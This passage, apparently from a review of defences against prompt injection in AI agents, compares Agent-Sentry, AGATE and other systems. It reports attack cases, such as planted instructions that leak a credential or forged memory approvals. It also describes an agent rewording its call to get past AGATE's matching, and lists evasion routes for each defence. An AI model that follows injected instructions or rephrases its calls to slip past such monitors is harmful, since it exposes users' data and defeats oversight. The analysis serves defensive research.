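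The system's results depend heavily on how closely new tasks resemble its training examples. On runs that Sequeira and colleagues generated for seven agents, it blocked 96.8 percent of attacks and let 96.4 percent of harmless runs finish. When they trained it on those runs and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it still blocked 90.9 percent of attacks but let only 64.4 percent of harmless runs finish. Those tasks often leave important details to outside text, and some use tools in an order that was not in the classifier's training data.

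A version with handwritten detectors instead of the trained classifier did better on the original tasks, allowing 79.1 percent of harmless runs. Sequeira and colleagues also fitted this version's rules to the same runs they tested it on, to match the information that competing systems get from their written policies. The fitted version produced the paper's headline figures for these tasks, blocking 94.3 percent of attacks and allowing 95.1 percent of harmless runs. The lower figures are a better guide for a company whose agent receives new kinds of requests.

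Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own account of where each value came from, and an injection may have corrupted that account. The software checks some of these claims against the text of the sources, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the agent's account. Some injected actions have no arguments from an untrusted source, although Sequeira and colleagues say there is always at least one. For example, an injection in an email could make the agent delete the owner's next meeting, and the meeting's identifier would come from the owner's calendar.

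### AGATE: permission and origin

AGATE separates the question of who authorized an action from the question of where its material came from. The earlier designs often combine the two. AGATE runs as ordinary code at the point where the agent's software carries out tool calls, and it uses no language model to make decisions.

The first check looks for permission from the operator, who sets up the agent, or from an approval that the agent's software recorded. By default, an approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session, for up to 30 minutes and three uses. If the recipient changes, the agent needs a new approval. Text can't grant permission, so a note in memory saying the user has approved all refunds has no effect.

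The second check registers 12-character fragments of what the agent reads, along with file names. Before the agent sends something across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fragments. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, a maintenance guide contains an instruction to copy a value from `checksum.txt` into an internet address record. The value stands for a secret credential, and anyone who controls that domain can read it. AGATE needs both checks because an agent may be allowed to update the record but not to put this value in it.

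Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack chains, in which a series of ordinary steps adds up to something harmful. 76 come from incidents and earlier studies, 49 test ways of delivering an attack, and 28 fill gaps in coverage. Each record includes at least one observation of an agent carrying out the attack or refusing it. The collection is useful for studying how such attacks work, but it doesn't test AGATE, and the paper gives no detection rate for AGATE. Zhang and colleagues added some of the later records only because the attack had worked on at least one platform.

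The evidence about AGATE itself comes from smaller tests. Across 12 scenarios with business tools, it denied between 19 and 28 calls, depending on how many tools the operator had authorized in advance. These counts include repeated attempts and don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented. In an earlier round, the agent made the call that the researchers were watching for in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only flag calls, and in two on a platform where it could block them. This difference isn't good evidence that blocking worked, because the instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's input had reached only the first platform.

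One of those two calls exposed a weakness in AGATE's text matching. A forged note in memory said that the user had approved the permanent deletion of some mail. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because the text matched an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the arguments for the same purpose. The new wording no longer matched, so the call to the deletion tool succeeded, though the tool was a harmless imitation.

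Legitimate reuse of data can also cause false denials. AGATE denied eight calls across six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five denials came from ordinary reuse of a file's contents, two from confusion over file names, and only one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result. They removed four other false denials by no longer checking the fields where an agent describes what a command is for, since that text isn't sent anywhere.

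### When a guarantee becomes an estimate

A context label can be too strict, but if the incoming data is labeled correctly, an attacker can't remove the label by choosing different words. An estimate of which inputs shaped an action lacks this protection. If the estimator misses a hostile email's influence on a payment, the policy engine will treat the payment as if only the owner had shaped it, and won't block it because of the email. If the agent also saves the result as trusted, later sessions will trust it too.

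Attackers can also aim for the cases that an estimator misses. Each of the three systems has an obvious target:

- **NeuroTaint:** An attacker could put the same instruction on two web pages. NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so the other page would still explain the call, and each might seem to have made no difference.
- **Agent-Sentry:** An attacker could send a convincing invoice that contains no instructions, only the wrong account number. Sequeira and colleagues say that their judge wouldn't reliably stop this.
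- **AGATE:** An attacker could ask the agent to rephrase or translate the stolen text before sending it.

A good score against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence. Sequeira and colleagues tried three phrasings of the injections and got similar results with each, but none was designed to imitate normal work. Zhang and colleagues did not test AGATE against attackers who know its rules, and leave that to future work. Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to expect much worse scores against such attackers.

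The defenders reply that even a perfect rule protects nobody once its users turn it off. Sequeira and colleagues tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks and found that it stopped 99.3 percent of attacks but completed only 31 percent of the ordinary work. Few companies would keep such an agent. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that users may tire of systems that ask them before every call and abandon them.

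This is a good argument for accepting estimates where the damage is small or reversible. It is weaker for payments, deletions and private data, where even a 3 percent miss rate gives an attacker who can try many times a reasonable chance of success. RTBAS is a better compromise for those actions because it uses the estimate to decide what the model may read, then enforces the resulting label strictly. Its errors make the agent less useful without giving a stranger's text the owner's authority. NeuroTaint could then examine finished runs for labels that were wrong from the start.

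Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. Even a perfect trace would not show whether an action was justified. The plumber's web page influenced the payment whether or not the account number on it was genuine, and only an independent check, such as a call to the plumber, would show whether it was.
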